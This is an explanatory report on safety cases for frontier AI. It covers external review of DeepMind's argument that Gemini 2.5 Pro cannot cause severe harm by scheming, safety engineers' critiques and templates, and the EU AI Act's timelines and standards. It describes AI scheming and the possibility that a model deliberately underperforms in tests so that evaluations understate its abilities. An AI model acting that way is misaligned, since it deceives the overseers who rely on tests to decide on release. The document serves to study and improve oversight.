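Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are recent. Feakins and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024 and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. In 2025 DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

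The argument is that, to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests indicate that Gemini has neither. Lacking either ability would be enough to prevent the harm, but the two findings are not independent, because both assume that the model did its best in the tests. If it deliberately underperformed, both could be wrong.

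Six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, spent about four person-months on the case and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They counted about three distinct tests of situational awareness among the eleven, because nine were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't proceed without changing a configuration file. They also pointed out that a model may not need much awareness if its prompt already contains the relevant information, so the context in use could supply an ability that was missing in a test.

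The reviewers challenged the first step with historical accidents. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Their other main example, a trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker because its losses of about $460 million fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Overall, they judged that the tests gave moderate support to claims about the tested behaviour and weak support to claims about real deployment. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a release decision or meant it as research. If it was research, they held it to stricter standards than its purpose required. They also praised the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

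### Safety engineers' criticism, and a proposal for templates

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is one check among many. Frontier AI safety cases mostly begin after training and argue that a model is safe because nobody found dangerous behaviour. People who write these cases often justify the approach by citing its record in other industries, but that record is relevant only if they also use those industries' methods.

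Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers list the hazards before training, remove those they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Developers continue this work until they retire the system. The earlier results on hidden triggers strengthen the argument for this approach, since records of where the training data came from might expose a trigger that random tests miss.

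But development records are less useful for a language model than for an engine. Engineers can calculate how a thicker turbine blade affects the risk of fracture, while developers still have to measure how a change in training data affects the rate of misstatements about tools, because nobody can calculate it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer.

Lee and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers discover a model's abilities after training, often have no agreed right answers to test against, and may depend on a supplier who changes the model without notice. Teams also use the same words differently, so one team's "robustness claim" may not match another's. Lee and colleagues therefore propose standard types of claim, argument and evidence, with templates for combining them. A reviewer could then compare cases and spot a missing argument,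 and developers could link each claim to live test results to see which claims need attention after an update.

One of their patterns is for tasks with no agreed right answer. The developer argues that the AI adds no more risk than the existing process. This is often the only comparison available, but it inherits any faults in that process, which may never have been formally checked. Templates can also encourage people to fill in boxes. Paterson and colleagues, who use templates themselves, warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

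### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases worsen developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Other critics worry that a company could present one persuasive argument and stop testing.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that safety engineers also reject. A proper case gathers evidence of risk throughout a system's life. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't remove a company's motive to approve its own product.

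Another reply is to make bias part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias in its list of defeaters. Outside reviewers can go further and try to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett's team did. They listed 20 defeaters in DeepMind's argument, ten of which DeepMind had already noted but left unresolved. Writing the case had evidently not stopped DeepMind from looking for flaws, but the reviewers still found ten more. The reviewers favour outside review, but their opinion isn't independent evidence because one of them helped to create the method they used.

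A newer worry is that AI tools can write a coherent case that nobody understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that whoever approves a system should have to explain the case, challenge it and predict how the system would behave. They have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet checked whether the tests work.

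### What EU law and standards require

For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires much of the same evidence as a safety case, though it does not require one by name. Under Article 9 of the 2024 text, providers must test a system before putting it on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to its intended purpose. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Neither article sets numerical thresholds, so providers must choose their own and justify them.

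High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it might misstate what its tools did. Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own laws, including the aviation rules that EASA is drafting.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

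A provider who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one, which took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

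BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. It deals with how a provider organises its work, so it won't specify how many cases of sepsis an alarm may miss. The other standards were still in development in October. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and it refers their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

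### When the model or its use changes

A safety case applies only to the system and conditions it describes. If the developer in the example replaces the model, the 6,000 clean responses are not direct evidence about the new one. The monitor's test is also out of date if the new model makes subtler mistakes, even if the monitor's software is unchanged. Even compressing a network to fit a car's computer can reduce its accuracy, so AMLAS includes repeating the tests on that computer.

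A company that builds on someone else's model may not know that the model has changed. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently give customers safety cases for their models. To see how a customer might use one, they adapted DeepMind's safety case for a fictional company that uses an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. They had to withdraw the inherited argument about human oversight. They also had to consider code already in robots that customers had bought, since switching off the agent wouldn't remove that code.

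The way a model is used can change even when the model does not. Paterson and colleagues report that when a prostate cancer system entered clinical use, staff found hazards missing from the original analysis. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit the first stage of AMLAS.

Developers can prepare for such changes by stating in advance what would invalidate the case. For example, the assistant described earlier, whose misstatements are a hundred times as common in responses with long chains of tool calls, exceeds the assistant claim's limit once those responses make up about 9% of the total. The developer could track that share daily without grading any responses, and reopen the case when it reaches, say, 7%.
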